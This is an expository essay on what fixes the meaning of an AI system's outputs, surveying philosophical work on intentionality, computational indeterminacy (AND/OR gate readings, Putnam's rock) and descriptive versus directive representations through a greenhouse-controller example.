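# What an AI system's output means, and what fixes its meaning

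## What would it take for an output to mean something?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, like all computers, produce physical states, such as a voltage on a wire, a row of numbers in memory, or a token (a numbered piece of text) that a language model selects. People read these states as reports ("the greenhouse is cold") or as orders ("switch the heater on"). To ask what an output means is to ask which of these readings, if any, is right, and what makes it right. Philosophers discuss this question under the heading of intentionality, the property of being about something. Engineers mostly settle it in advance by specifying the output's meaning in a data sheet.

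An *output state* is a physical or numerical condition that a system produces, such as five volts on a wire, described without saying what it stands for. A *statement* is something that can be true or false, such as "the greenhouse is cold". Philosophers often use the term "proposition" here. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) does too, in discussing how to explain AI systems by what they take to be true and what they aim at. A voltage is not true or false by itself, so getting from it to a statement takes an *interpretation map*, a rule that assigns statements, beliefs or commands to a system's states. The line in an installation manual that pairs five volts with "cold" is a very small interpretation map.

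In *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, the computer scientist John McCarthy (1979) used an early and more general map, a predicate B(s, p) that holds when a machine in state s believes the sentence p. The simplest B for a thermostat gives it three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot, or OK) and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy took the sentences from his own language for convenience and did not assume that the machine stores any sentences. He also sketched a slightly richer B, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and admitted that it was not clear which B was better. This is close to *underdetermination*, in which several interpretation maps fit all the evidence equally well.

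The *consumer* of an output is whatever receives and uses it: a motor, a memory cell, a program, or a gardener who glances at an indicator lamp. The consumer matters because an output can be read in two ways. On a *descriptive reading*, the output describes how things are, so a mismatch with the world is an error in the output, as when a log shows "cold" on a hot afternoon. On a *directive reading*, the output specifies what to do, so a mismatch is a failure of execution, as when the order "heater on" goes out and the heater stays off. This distinction is standard in the study of minds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Mental Representation* entry credits it to the philosopher Ruth Millikan's 1984 work and uses the terms "indicative" and "imperative".

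### A greenhouse controller

A greenhouse controller can serve as a toy example. The greenhouse has two temperature sensors, one by the door and one over the far bench. Each sensor puts five volts on its line when the air around it is below 10 °C, and zero volts otherwise. Both lines run into the controller, which has a single output wire. The controller puts five volts on that wire when both sensor lines carry five volts, and zero volts otherwise.

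In one installation, the far end of the wire connects to a relay, an electrically operated switch that turns on a heater. Converting an output into an external effect like this is called *actuation*. In the other installation, the wire connects to a memory cell, which stores one bit, and the owner's software displays "cold" for every hour in which the cell received five volts.

| Air by the door | Air over the bench | Output wire | Wire runs to heater relay | Wire runs to memory cell |
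|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 10 °C | below 10 °C | 5 volts | heater on | "cold" recorded |
| below 10 °C | 10 °C or more | 0 volts | heater off | nothing recorded |
| 10 °C or more | below 10 °C | 0 volts | heater off | nothing recorded |
| 10 °C or more | 10 °C or more | 0 volts | heater off | nothing recorded |

The voltages in the middle column are the same for both installations. Someone who clips a voltmeter to the wire, and cannot see where the wire ends, could take readings for ten winters without finding out whether the controller runs a heater or keeps a diary. (A real relay coil draws far more current than a memory cell does. Suppose that the installer has put an amplifier at the far end, so that the load on the wire is equal. An observer who measured the current and guessed "relay" would in any case have learned something about the consumer, which is a different thing from finding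 a command in the voltage.)

The difference between the two readings matters when something breaks. Suppose a leaking hose drips cold water on both sensors on a warm day. The wire goes to five volts, the memory cell records "cold", and the record is false. Now suppose that on a cold night the wire to the relay is at five volts, but the heater's element has burnt out. The greenhouse stays cold, but the controller is not at fault. McCarthy had a similar case at home, where the upstairs rooms were too hot and he wondered whether one of two thermostats had a mistaken belief about the temperature. Neither did. A controller had sent a signal to shut off the hot water, but a stuck valve kept it flowing.

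The hose can also make the relay close in the heater installation, so that the heater comes on and a warm greenhouse gets warmer. The heater has executed the order correctly. The order was bad, but it wasn't false, because orders can't be false.

### Three questions about one wire

People easily confuse three questions about the controller: which logical function it computes, whether its output describes or directs, and what the output is about. Each answer can change while the other two stay the same. Moving the wire from the memory cell to the relay turns the output from a record into a command, but the logic is the same and the output is still about the air in the greenhouse. Moving the sensors and the memory cell into a wine cellar changes only what the output is about. And if an engineer decides that zero volts counts as "1", the AND gate becomes an OR gate, even though the wire and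 sensors haven't moved.

Much of what fixes the logical function is physical, but a mere match between physical and logical states is not enough to fix it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 as 1, the rock goes through the sequence 0101, as a NOT gate does when its output feeds back into its input. If a match between two series of states were enough for computing, the rock would compute. Many philosophers therefore require more. Causal accounts require each physical state to cause the next, but the sun causes the changes in the rock. Counterfactual accounts require the pattern to hold in circumstances that did not arise, but a rock at temperature T in the evening would cool down.

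The greenhouse controller passes both tests. The sensor voltages cause the output voltage, and if the bench had been warm, the wire would have stayed at zero. The physics therefore gives a real and stable pattern of voltages, but it doesn't determine which voltage counts as 1. Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, argues that facts outside the device must determine this, because the gate is physically the same under either description. He suggests that the relevant fact is what the voltages represent. If he is right, the logical function depends partly on what the voltages represent, so the two questions are distinct but not independent.

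A device's wiring narrows the choice between reading its output as a description and reading it as a command, but doesn't settle it. An output that ends in a relay looks like a command, and one that ends in a memory cell looks like a record. But McCarthy wrote that his thermostat, when it believes the room is too cold, sends the furnace a message "saying so", which makes the message a report. A few lines later he remarked that the thermostat communicates only commands. He was describing the same kind of wire both times, and both descriptions are reasonable. We can read five volts at the relay as the order "heat", or as the report "it is cold", sent to a machine that someone built to heat whenever it receives that report. The history of the design may decide between these readings, for example if the designer's drawings label the wire "heater on", and so may a convention among the users. If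 nobody designed the device with labels in mind, there may be no such history or convention to consult.

Ward (2026) complains that philosophers have relied almost entirely on descriptive examples, although neuroscientists and psychologists routinely ascribe states that do not describe, such as motor commands. This neglect matters in practice when the system is an AI. As Chalmers points out, believing that a war has broken out is very different from having a war as a goal, even though both states can involve the same statement.

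What an output is *about* seems to depend on its causes, but an output has many causes. Five volts on the controller's wire goes with a certain electrical resistance in the sensors, the temperature of their casings, the air around them and, on most nights, the weather outside. The voltage is physically related to all of these, and physics doesn't determine which one the output is about. The builder's purpose seems to matter more here. If the builder chose 10 °C because tomatoes do badly below it, one might say that the output is about danger to tomatoes. If a learning procedure instead adjusted the threshold over several seasons according to which plants survived, the training history replaces the builder's purpose. Whether that history can determine what the output is about equally well is disputed. The owner may also ignore all of this and go by the label on the display, which reads "cold".

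### Borrowed meaning and meaning of one's own

The owner's label is a clear case of user-given meaning. The output means "cold" because people treat it that way, and if they agreed to treat it as "pump failure" instead, it would mean that. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) describes intrinsic meaning, by contrast, as meaning that representations and outputs have in themselves, independently of how outside agents such as humans interpret them. People usually credit themselves with intrinsic meaning, but printed books have only the user-given kind.

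McCarthy held, partly as a provocation, that it is legitimate to ascribe beliefs to a thermostat. He wrote that the thermostat need not understand the concept "too cold", because the structure of the sentence "The room is too cold" is "a part of our language, not its". He then considered a thermostat whose wires to the furnace have been cut, so that its output no longer has a consumer. He still wanted to say that it knows whether the room is too cold, because saying so might help whoever comes to repair it.

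In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argues that people speak only metaphorically when they attribute beliefs to thermostats and automatic doors, and that they do so because tools are extensions of human purposes. Real beliefs have, among other things, a direction of fit, which means that they are supposed to match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. Searle thought that a thermostat was not even a candidate for having beliefs.

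McCarthy and Searle disagree less about thermostats than about people. Both attribute the sentence "the room is too cold" to the human observer's language. But McCarthy thought that ascribing beliefs is perhaps never logically required, even for humans, so a useful ascription to a machine is not obviously inferior to one made to a human. For Searle, the study of the mind starts from the fact that humans have beliefs and thermostats do not, and any theory that denies this is thereby refuted. Chalmers grants that a thermostat may have no beliefs in the ordinary sense, but finds it plausible that it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This wording avoids the question of whether the thermostat has a mind, but leaves unexplained what makes its state a representation of 60 degrees. Chalmers acknowledges that the exact conditions still need work.

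In *On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems*, Quigley and Maynard (2026) offer a way to grade how far a system's meaning is its own rather than borrowed. An evaluator writes down an "intended interpretation", a map from symbols to the meanings they are supposed to have, and scores the system against it. The map by itself doesn't give the system any meaning. For the system to have meaning of its own, the mechanisms that link symbols to meanings must run inside it, and in a stricter version the system must also have acquired them by learning or evolution. The greenhouse controller does badly by this standard. The comparison with 10 °C runs inside the equipment, but the step from five volts to "cold" happens in the owner's software and the owner's head, and the equipment learned none of it.

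The best-known form of the worry is the *symbol grounding problem*, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad set out in 1990. It grew out of Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows English rules for matching Chinese characters by their shapes, and hands out answers that a native speaker could have written. The people outside understand the characters, but he doesn't. *The Symbol Grounding Problem* compares this to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more characters. Harnad asked how the meanings of symbols could be intrinsic to a system "rather than just parasitic on the meanings in our heads". Searle aimed his argument at every kind of computer program, including neural networks, while Harnad was concerned only with systems that do nothing but manipulate symbols by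 rule. He thought that a mixed system, whose symbols were tied to sensory input, might solve the problem. Quigley and Maynard, writing in January 2026, still consider it open.

Searle added a variant, very close to the greenhouse example, in which he put the man and his rule book inside a robot. Some of the characters now reach the man from a television camera, and some of those he hands out drive the motors in the robot's arms and legs, but nobody has told him this. Searle concluded that the robot has no mental states, and many people who work on AI reject that conclusion. Even if they are right, the man cannot tell from the shape of a character whether he is answering a question or moving a leg when he hands it over.

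## Can the same physical device compute different logical functions?

Without its sensors and heater, the greenhouse controller is a logic gate, a device whose output voltage depends in a regular way on its input voltages. Engineers describe gates with Boolean functions, which take inputs that are each 1 (true) or 0 (false) and return 1 or 0. AND returns 1 only when both inputs are 1, and OR returns 1 when at least one of them is. As the table shows, the gate is an AND gate if high voltage counts as 1 and an OR gate if low voltage counts as 1.

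| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | High counts as 1 | Low counts as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

The fourth column is the truth table of AND, and the fifth, read from the bottom up, is the truth table of OR. Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021), in *The indeterminacy of computation*, trace the idea to the electronic engineer Ralph Slutz, who gave essentially the same example in about 1950. They conclude that neither labelling is a more correct description of what the gate does, although in practice data sheets use only one.

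In the greenhouse, the two labellings correspond to two sentences. "Both spots are below 10 °C" is true when the wire carries five volts, and "at least one spot is at 10 °C or more" is true when it carries zero. By De Morgan's law, each sentence is the negation of the other, so an owner who knows which labelling is in use learns the same thing from the wire either way.

Exchanging 1 and 0 everywhere changes the function computed by 12 of the 16 two-input gates. There are 16 because a two-input function is fixed by its outputs in four rows, which gives 2⁴ possibilities. The exchange turns a function f into its *dual*, which returns NOT f(NOT x, NOT y) for inputs x and y. It swaps row 0, 0 with row 1, 1, swaps row 0, 1 with row 1, 0, and flips every output. A function therefore stays the same only if its outputs for 0, 0 and 1, 1 are opposite and its outputs for 0, 1 and 1, 0 are opposite too.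 The outputs for 0, 0 and 0, 1 can be chosen freely and determine the other two, so 2 × 2 = 4 functions stay the same. The other 12 form six pairs of duals. Fresco and Miłkowski also give the number 12 in *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet*.

| Function | Function after the swap |
|---|---|
| x AND y | x OR y |
| NAND (not both) | NOR (neither) |
| XOR (exactly one) | XNOR (both or neither) |
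| x AND NOT y | x OR NOT y |
| y AND NOT x | y OR NOT x |
| always 0 | always 1 |
| x, y, NOT x, NOT y | unchanged |

The four two-input functions that are their own duals each ignore one input, so every two-input gate that uses both inputs has a second reading. Some three-input exceptions do use all their inputs, such as the majority function, which returns whichever value most of its inputs have. Exceptions quickly become rare, though, as the number of inputs grows. Of the 2^(2ⁿ) functions with n inputs, 2^(2ⁿ⁻¹) are their own duals, which is 16 out of 256 for three inputs and 65,536 out of more than four billion for five. Fresco and colleagues use this count against the suggestion that only small and uninteresting systems have the problem. But the count gives every function equal weight, and engineers and evolution don't produce functions at random, so it doesn't show how often real circuits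 are affected.

A device's numerical inputs and outputs can also be interpreted in two ways. In *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir consider a device that adds its inputs, so that 2 and 3 give 5. If each quantity x stands for 2ˣ instead, the same inputs stand for 4 and 8, the output stands for 32, and the device multiplies. A slide rule works this way. Its user adds lengths and reads off a product because the scales are logarithmic.

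### A gate with three voltage levels

So far this could pass for a quirk of notation, since anyone can translate the AND description into the OR description and back. But Shagrir found a gate that has both descriptions even when the higher voltage counts as 1 in each. In *Content, Computation and Externalism*, from 2001, he describes a gate that is sensitive to three ranges: low (0–2.5 volts), middle (2.5–5 volts) and high (5–10 volts). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle in every other case. To use it as an ordinary two-valued gate, an engineer has to put two of the three ranges together, and can cut the scale at 5 volts or at 2.5 volts. (The order of the inputs makes no difference, so six rows are enough.)

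| Inputs | Output | Cut at 5 volts: only high counts as 1 | Cut at 2.5 volts: middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

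The gate is an AND gate if anything above 5 volts counts as true and anything lower counts as false, but it is an OR gate if the threshold is 2.5 volts. When both inputs are between 2.5 and 5 volts, the same physical event counts as two false inputs giving a false output under the 5-volt threshold, and as two true inputs giving a true output under the 2.5-volt threshold.

The physics does restrict how the ranges can be grouped. Suppose we count both the low and high ranges as 0 and the middle range as 1. Two low inputs then count as 0, 0 and give 0. A low input and a high input also count as 0, 0, but they give 1. The same inputs would have two different outputs, so this grouping doesn't yield a function.

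Papayannopoulos and colleagues argue that philosophers have treated two problems as one under the name "computational indeterminacy". *Functional indeterminacy* concerns which physical states to group together as one type, such as whether to put the cut at 5 or 2.5 volts. *Interpretative indeterminacy* concerns what the types stand for once they are grouped, such as whether high means true or false. Both are cases of underdetermination, but they arise at different steps of the interpretation map.

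Regrouping can change a gate's function in ways that swapping 1s and 0s cannot. Papayannopoulos and colleagues show this with a gate whose output is high when exactly one input is high, low when both inputs are low, and middle otherwise. If only high counts as 1, the gate computes XOR. If middle and high both count as 1, it computes OR. Swapping 1s and 0s turns AND into OR, because they are duals, but it turns XOR into XNOR, so the difference here comes entirely from the grouping.

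The consequences are bigger when gates are combined, because the same device, running on the same voltages, can be either an adder or a pair of identical OR gates. Shagrir feeds the same two inputs into his three-level gate and a three-level XOR-type gate, and reads the two outputs side by side. With the cut at 5 volts, the pair adds, since 1 and 1 give "10", which is two in binary. With the cut at 2.5 volts, both gates are OR gates, and 1 and 1 give "11". Shagrir (2022), in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, extends the construction to circuits with any number of gates. He thinks engineers could probably build such circuits, though perhaps only at great cost.

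### Can a rock compute everything?

Shagrir claims only that some systems compute two or more functions. In 1988, the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued for the much stronger claim that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine with a limited number of states and a rule for passing from one to the next. Putnam's proof assumes that physical fields are continuous and that the object is never in exactly the same total state twice. A rock meets the second condition because its atoms keep shifting and its temperature drifts. Shagrir illustrates the proof with a rock watched for six minutes and an automaton that alternates between two states, P and Q. The last column of the table adds a second automaton that cycles through R, S and T.

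| Time | Total physical state of the rock | First automaton | Second automaton |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | p0 | P | R |
| 12:01 | p1 | Q | S |
| 12:02 | p2 | P | T |
| 12:03 | p3 | Q | R |
| 12:04 | p4 | P | S |
| 12:05 | p5 | Q | T |
| 12:06 | p6 | P | R |

The mapping defines P as "the rock is in p0 or p2 or p4 or p6" and Q as "the rock is in p1 or p3 or p5", so the rock goes from P to Q and back at the required times. It defines R, S and T with their own lists in the same way. Since the rock never repeats a state, no state has to go on two lists, and such lists can be made for any automaton.

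Searle made a similar claim in 1992, writing that the wall behind him contained so many moving molecules that some pattern among them had the same structure as WordStar, a word-processing program of the time. He added that a big enough wall would implement any program, including any that a brain runs. Searle gave no proof, but the philosopher Jack Copeland later proved a version of the claim and used it to criticise the notion of implementation behind it.

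If these arguments work, we learn nothing about a device from the statement that it computes f. Shagrir points out that they would also make much of computer science pointless. Programmers work hard to replace slow algorithms with fast ones, but a rock would already be solving every problem with both.

Both arguments assume that a match between an object's states and a program's states is enough, and most critics attack this premise. According to Papayannopoulos and colleagues, Chalmers adds causal and modal constraints, much like the causal and counterfactual requirements that the rock in the morning sun failed. Putnam's rock fails them too. Under the automaton's rule, P is always followed by Q. But if someone had splashed the rock with water at 12:02, it would have entered a total state that isn't in the table, and the mapping doesn't specify what would come next. The rock also fails the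 causal requirement, because p0, p2, p4 and p6 have nothing in common except their places on a list that someone drew up afterwards.

Inputs and outputs are a further problem for Putnam's argument about the rock. He noted that his proof covers automata without them and doesn't carry over directly to automata that have them. It can be extended if the inputs and outputs are as abstract as the internal states. But if a program has to respond to real key presses by putting real letters on a screen, the rock can't implement it. Putnam thought this did little to help his opponents, because the only remaining difference between a rock and a brain would be their inputs and outputs, and a theory of mind that rests on that difference alone is a form of behaviourism.

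The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2013), asks how much of the computation happens in the mapping from a device's physical states to answers. Suppose someone claims that a rock factors large numbers. To read the factors off the rock, she needs a table that pairs its states with the right answers, and to make that table she has to factor the numbers herself. The rock doesn't get her the answers any faster. If all the computation happens in the mapping, the mapping is no evidence that the device computes anything. With a real computer, the mapping from voltages to digits is short, it is the same for every problem, and it doesn't contain the answers.

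This test works best on hard problems. Computing AND for two digits is so easy that a person reading the voltages could do it in her head, so with a single gate it is hard to rule out that the computation happened in the mapping and not in the gate. That is easy to rule out when the circuit is large and the mapping stays small.

Neither Chalmers's constraints nor Aaronson's test settles whether Shagrir's three-level gate computes AND or OR. The gate satisfies the constraints under both groupings of its voltages: the voltages cause one another, the ranges are natural ones, and the truth table holds for every combination of inputs, including those that never occur. Relabelling or regrouping the voltages also takes almost no computation, so both mappings pass Aaronson's test. These replies answer the objection that even a rock implements every computation (a similar worry arises when researchers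 look for algorithms inside neural networks), but they leave a smaller problem, since some systems still count as performing more than one computation. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that Chalmers grants this and doesn't find it alarming.

### Fixing the function by what the voltages represent

Shagrir thinks that the remainder does need an answer, and that the answer is content, meaning what the voltages represent. His 2001 argument starts from the claim that one system can implement several formal structures at once. But when we classify systems by what they compute, we count only the structure that matters for the task. If two people each use a box to add, the boxes are computationally equivalent for that purpose, even if only one of them also works as a pair of OR gates. Something must pick out the structure that matters, and Shagrir argues that it is what the states represent.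 Mark Sprevak reached a similar conclusion from the two-level gate. According to Dewhurst's *Individuation Without Representation* (2016), Sprevak holds that we cannot say whether a gate is AND or OR until we know whether five volts represents 1 or 0.

More recently, in an exchange with the philosopher Frances Egan, Shagrir described connecting the same gate to a robot arm in two ways. The gate's output is high when at least one input is high, and its inputs come from touch sensors on the left and right of the arm's gripping surface. In the first set-up, high voltage represents touch, and contact on either side is enough to move the arm. In the second, low voltage represents touch, and the arm moves only when there is contact on both sides. We would explain the arm's movements by saying that the gate computes OR in the first set-up and AND in the second. Since the gate is the same, Shagrir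 again traces the difference to what the voltages represent.

One objection is that content seems to make no difference to a computer, since a pocket calculator goes on computing exactly as before if we decide that its digits stand for apples and oranges. Shagrir agrees about the calculator, but he claims that a change of content does matter when it leads us to group the physical states differently, as when we move the cut from 5 volts to 2.5.

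A more serious objection is circularity. Many philosophers hope to explain what mental states represent partly by what the brain computes. If what the brain computes depends in turn on what its states represent, the explanation is circular. Dewhurst presses this point, following the philosopher Gualtiero Piccinini. Shagrir replies that the circularity is harmless as long as one has an independent account of representation. That reply is fair, but on Shagrir's view we can't first work out which function an AI system computes and then infer from it what the system's output means, because we need to know at least some of the meaning to identify the function.

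### Fixing it by the voltages alone

Dewhurst avoids the circle by denying that the logical function is part of what a device computes. Take a gate whose output is high only when both inputs are high, and another whose output is high when at least one is. Neither is an AND or OR gate in itself, but they respond differently to one high and one low input, so anyone with a voltmeter can tell them apart. For Dewhurst, this difference is enough to say what each device computes. The account also handles the three-level gate, because the gate's full table of voltages is a complete description, and the AND and OR readings come from our decision to group three levels into two. *Miscomputing Individualistically* defends the related view that neither a system's surroundings nor its role in a larger system affects its computational structure.

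This view gives a definite answer about what each device computes, but it counts too many devices as computing different things. Dewhurst accepts that a two-level adder and a three-level adder compute different things, even though they produce the same sums. He admits that his argument, taken to the extreme, might imply that no two devices ever compute the same thing, since no two are physically identical. To avoid this, he considers letting experts decide which physical properties are relevant. Fresco and colleagues object that on Dewhurst's view, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would not compute the same function, and neither would two electrical AND gates that run on different voltages. This is a serious problem, because we use the idea of computation mainly to say what different machines have in common.

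Fresco and Miłkowski try to keep the non-semantic approach while avoiding this problem. They ignore the exact voltages and compare devices by how many distinct digits they process, how many processing units they have, and how inputs relate to outputs. By these criteria, a gate that runs on slightly different voltages computes the same thing as the original, and a hydraulic gate can too.

But the comparison with the hydraulic gate raises the original question again. Suppose the hydraulic gate's output pressure is high only when both input pressures are high. If we match high pressure with high voltage, the hydraulic gate is equivalent to the electrical gate whose output is high only when both inputs are. If we match high pressure with low voltage, it is equivalent to the electrical gate whose output is high when at least one input is. Nothing about water or electricity determines which matching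 is correct. Fresco and Miłkowski also have to look outside the gate, because they say that whether a device counts as an AND gate depends at least in part on how the system around it uses its output.

### Fixing it by what the device is for

Several philosophers appeal to factors outside the gate to determine its function, in the sense in which the heart's function is to pump blood. Piccinini's *Computation without Representation* holds that computations can be interpreted, but that their functional properties, as specified by a mechanistic explanation, determine which computations they are. Papayannopoulos and colleagues report that in Piccinini's later work, the relevant function can vary with how the device interacts with its close environment.

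Suppose the greenhouse sensors now have three levels, with high voltage for freezing air, medium for chilly air and low for warm air, and both feed into Shagrir's three-level gate. If the output goes to a heater relay that closes above 5 volts, the heater comes on only when both spots are freezing, and it makes sense to call the gate an AND gate. If the relay closes above 2.5 volts, the heater comes on when either spot is chilly or freezing, and the gate serves as an OR gate. The relay's threshold determines how the voltages are grouped, and no one has to decide what they represent. If the owner attaches both relays to the output wire, the gate does both jobs at once.

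The first relay closes at high voltage, but that doesn't make high voltage mean "true". One can still describe the gate as an OR gate whose output of 0 switches on the heater. So the relay's threshold removes the functional indeterminacy but not the interpretative indeterminacy. Some writers accept this because they don't consider assigning truth values part of the computation.

Shagrir also objects that the consumer may be as indeterminate as the gate. A relay has one fixed threshold, but the next stage could instead be another three-level gate, and so could each stage after it, leaving the whole system with two consistent descriptions. Some defenders of the functional approach respond by appealing to facts about the system's environment. They then need a theory of which effects count as functions, and that isn't easy to supply for a device that nobody designed and natural selection didn't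 shape. For a trained AI system, the obvious but disputed candidate for what determines its functions is its training history.

Biologists face this problem with real cells. Fresco and colleagues discuss a locust neuron that helps the animal detect objects on a collision course with it. The cell body can be described as adding its inputs or, if the inputs are logarithms, as multiplying the numbers they represent. Nothing in the cell body's own inputs and outputs favours either description. To choose between them, a scientist has to find evidence in neighbouring structures, such as evidence that the incoming signals really are logarithms. Fresco and colleagues consider this an extra step in the explanation, not a defect. They speculate that brains exploit the indeterminacy by using one piece of tissue for several tasks.

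### Does anything need fixing?

Egan thinks it is a mistake to look for a deciding factor. In her *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, she argues that the two robot arms behave differently because their gates receive different voltages. How the gate responds to those voltages is a fact about its internal causal organisation. The relevant facts outside the gate are also causal and don't concern what represents what. One can interpret the gate as OR under some input voltages and as AND under others, but she holds that specifying its behaviour under each input fully settles its computational description.

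Egan is right that nobody needs the words "touch" or "true" to predict the arm, since a full table of voltages and a wiring diagram are enough. But Shagrir had anticipated this kind of reply. On Egan's theory, a computational explanation specifies which mathematical function a system computes. She treats that function as part of the theory proper and everyday content as a gloss. If nothing in the theory distinguishes the OR explanation from the AND explanation, the mathematical function looks like a gloss too. In her reply, Egan identifies nothing beyond the causal facts shared by both descriptions that makes OR the right function for one arm and AND the right function for the other.

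A table of voltages also leaves out what counts as a mistake. Suppose the three-level gate ages, so that two middle inputs now produce 2.4 volts instead of something between 2.5 and 5. On the AND reading the gate still works, because 0, 0 still gives 0. On the OR reading it has failed, because 1, 1 now gives 0. The owner whose heater relay closes above 5 volts can therefore keep the gate, but the owner whose relay closes above 2.5 volts should replace it. Swapping true and false never makes an error under one reading acceptable under the other, since any error in an AND gate is also an error in the OR gate that one gets by relabelling it. That is a reason to worry more about how to group the voltages than about which voltage means "true".

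## Can outputs alone show whether a system is acting or describing?

Suppose an observer knows which function the greenhouse controller computes and how to group its voltages. She still can't tell whether five volts on the wire is an order to heat or a record of cold. More output data won't help her, for the following reason:

1. The controllers in the two greenhouse installations give the same output for every possible combination of inputs.
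2. The first controller's output goes to a heater relay, and the second's goes to a memory cell.
3. Because of this difference, the first output is an order and the second is only a record.
4. A test that looks only at outputs, or only at which inputs produce which outputs, has the same data for both controllers, so it must give the same verdict on both.
5. The test is therefore wrong about at least one of them.

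The argument also applies to systems more complex than the controller. Suppose a neural network outputs the move a strong human chess player would most likely make in a given position. A newspaper can print the output as a prediction about a match in progress, and an online chess account can play it as a move. Both could use the same copy of the network, so testing it on a million more positions wouldn't distinguish the two uses.

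Over a whole winter, the two greenhouse wires won't carry the same sequence of voltages. The heater warms the air, so cold spells end sooner in the greenhouse that has one, and an observer with the local weather records might suspect there is a heater. But the function from inputs to outputs is still the same, and the clue comes from the warmer air. The clue isn't conclusive either, because an owner who checks the diary every hour and lights a stove whenever it shows "cold" would shorten the cold spells just as much.

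Step 3 is the easiest to dispute. McCarthy called the signal from his thermostat a report in one place and a command in another. Someone who sees no real difference could hold that both controllers produce reports and just send them to different recipients. Defending step 3 requires explaining what makes an output an order or a record, and why the consumer is relevant.

### Shopping lists and food calls

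The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe (1957), in *Intention*, compared a shopper's list with the list that a detective makes while following the shopper around. By the end the two lists may be the same word for word. But as the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)* (1998) explains, if a list doesn't match the basket, the detective corrects his list, while the shopper changes what is in the basket. Searle and other philosophers later called this a difference in direction of fit. The detective's list should be read as a description and the shopper's as a directive.

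Anscombe also describes a doctor who tells a patient, in front of a nurse, that the nurse will take him to the operating theatre. The same words inform the patient and give the nurse an order. Anscombe didn't think a theory could rest on an intuitive grasp of the difference between predicting and intending. Her own test was whether it makes sense to ask "Why?" as a request for a reason for acting. It makes sense to ask this of someone who announces that she is going to open a window, but not of someone who announces that she is going to sneeze. The test works less well for machines, because a machine's answer to "Why?" is another output that the observer has to interpret.

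Millikan's *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (1995) ties the two directions of fit to biological function. For Millikan, the function of a type of thing is what past examples did that explains why the type still exists. They need not have succeeded often. Most blinks are false alarms, but a few keep something out of the eye. A representation is directive if its function is to guide whatever uses it into bringing about what it represents, as a blueprint does. A representation is descriptive if its user's way of responding can succeed as designed only when a certain condition holds. For example, a belief that there is an umbrella in the hall closet helps someone stay dry only if the umbrella is there.

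Millikan's main claim is that the simplest representations describe and direct at once. She calls them *pushmi-pullyu* representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories that faces both ways. When a hen finds food, she calls and her chicks come. The call's function is to bring the chicks to the food, so it is directive, with a content like "come here and eat". It works only if there is food, so it is also descriptive, with a content like "here is food". The chicks probably run in direct response to the call, without inferring what to do from a belief about food and a desire to eat. Purely descriptive and purely directive representations require a more complex mind, because the animal must combine facts with goals to use them.

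On this approach, a signal's consumer fixes its content. Vervet monkeys run into trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. David Papineau's *Teleosemantics* holds that each call is true when the listeners' response to it would help them survive. If the listeners began to respond differently to a call, and the new response kept them alive, the call would come to represent something else.

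A version of step 3 holds on Millikan's account. The relay responds to five volts in only one way, so the output to the relay is both an order to heat and a report of cold. That would explain why both of McCarthy's descriptions of his thermostat sound reasonable. The memory cell's record, however, isn't tied to any particular action. The owner can use it to choose hardier plants or to complain to the seller of her insulation, and both uses require it to be true.

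One weakness of the account is that it makes content depend on the consumer's history as well as on the wiring, and a machine built yesterday has very little history. It is also unclear whether any representation is purely descriptive. If a record gets its truth condition from what its consumers successfully do with it, that truth condition always depends partly on action. The difference between a record and a pushmi-pullyu representation then looks like a matter of degree, depending on how many other facts and goals come between the output and the action.

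### How much does a signal describe, and how much does it direct?

A game from the philosopher David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) lets us quantify this. A sender sees the world but can only produce signs, and a receiver can act but sees only the signs. They agree on which acts are good in each state of the world. According to Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, one reason the model had little influence at first was that Lewis assumed rational players who already had thoughts about things. Later versions, many of them by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, drop this assumption, which makes them more useful for thinking about machines.

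In a greenhouse version, the sender is a wind gauge and the receiver is the motor of a vent in the west wall. The wind comes from the west or the east with equal probability. The gauge sends a high or low voltage, and the motor closes or opens the vent. Both score 1 if the vent closes in a west wind or opens in an east wind, and 0 otherwise. The gauge has four strategies: it can match voltages to winds in two ways, always send high, or always send low. The motor also has four. Of the 16 combinations, two always score 1, two always score 0, and the other 12 score 1 half the time.

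Simple learning can lead to perfect coordination. In a common model, the gauge has an urn for each wind, which starts with one ball for each voltage, and the motor has an urn for each voltage, which starts with one ball for each movement. Each draws a ball from the matching urn, produces the voltage or movement marked on it, and puts it back. After a success, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn. Over many rounds, one of the two perfect codes can become dominant, although nobody decided what a high voltage should mean.

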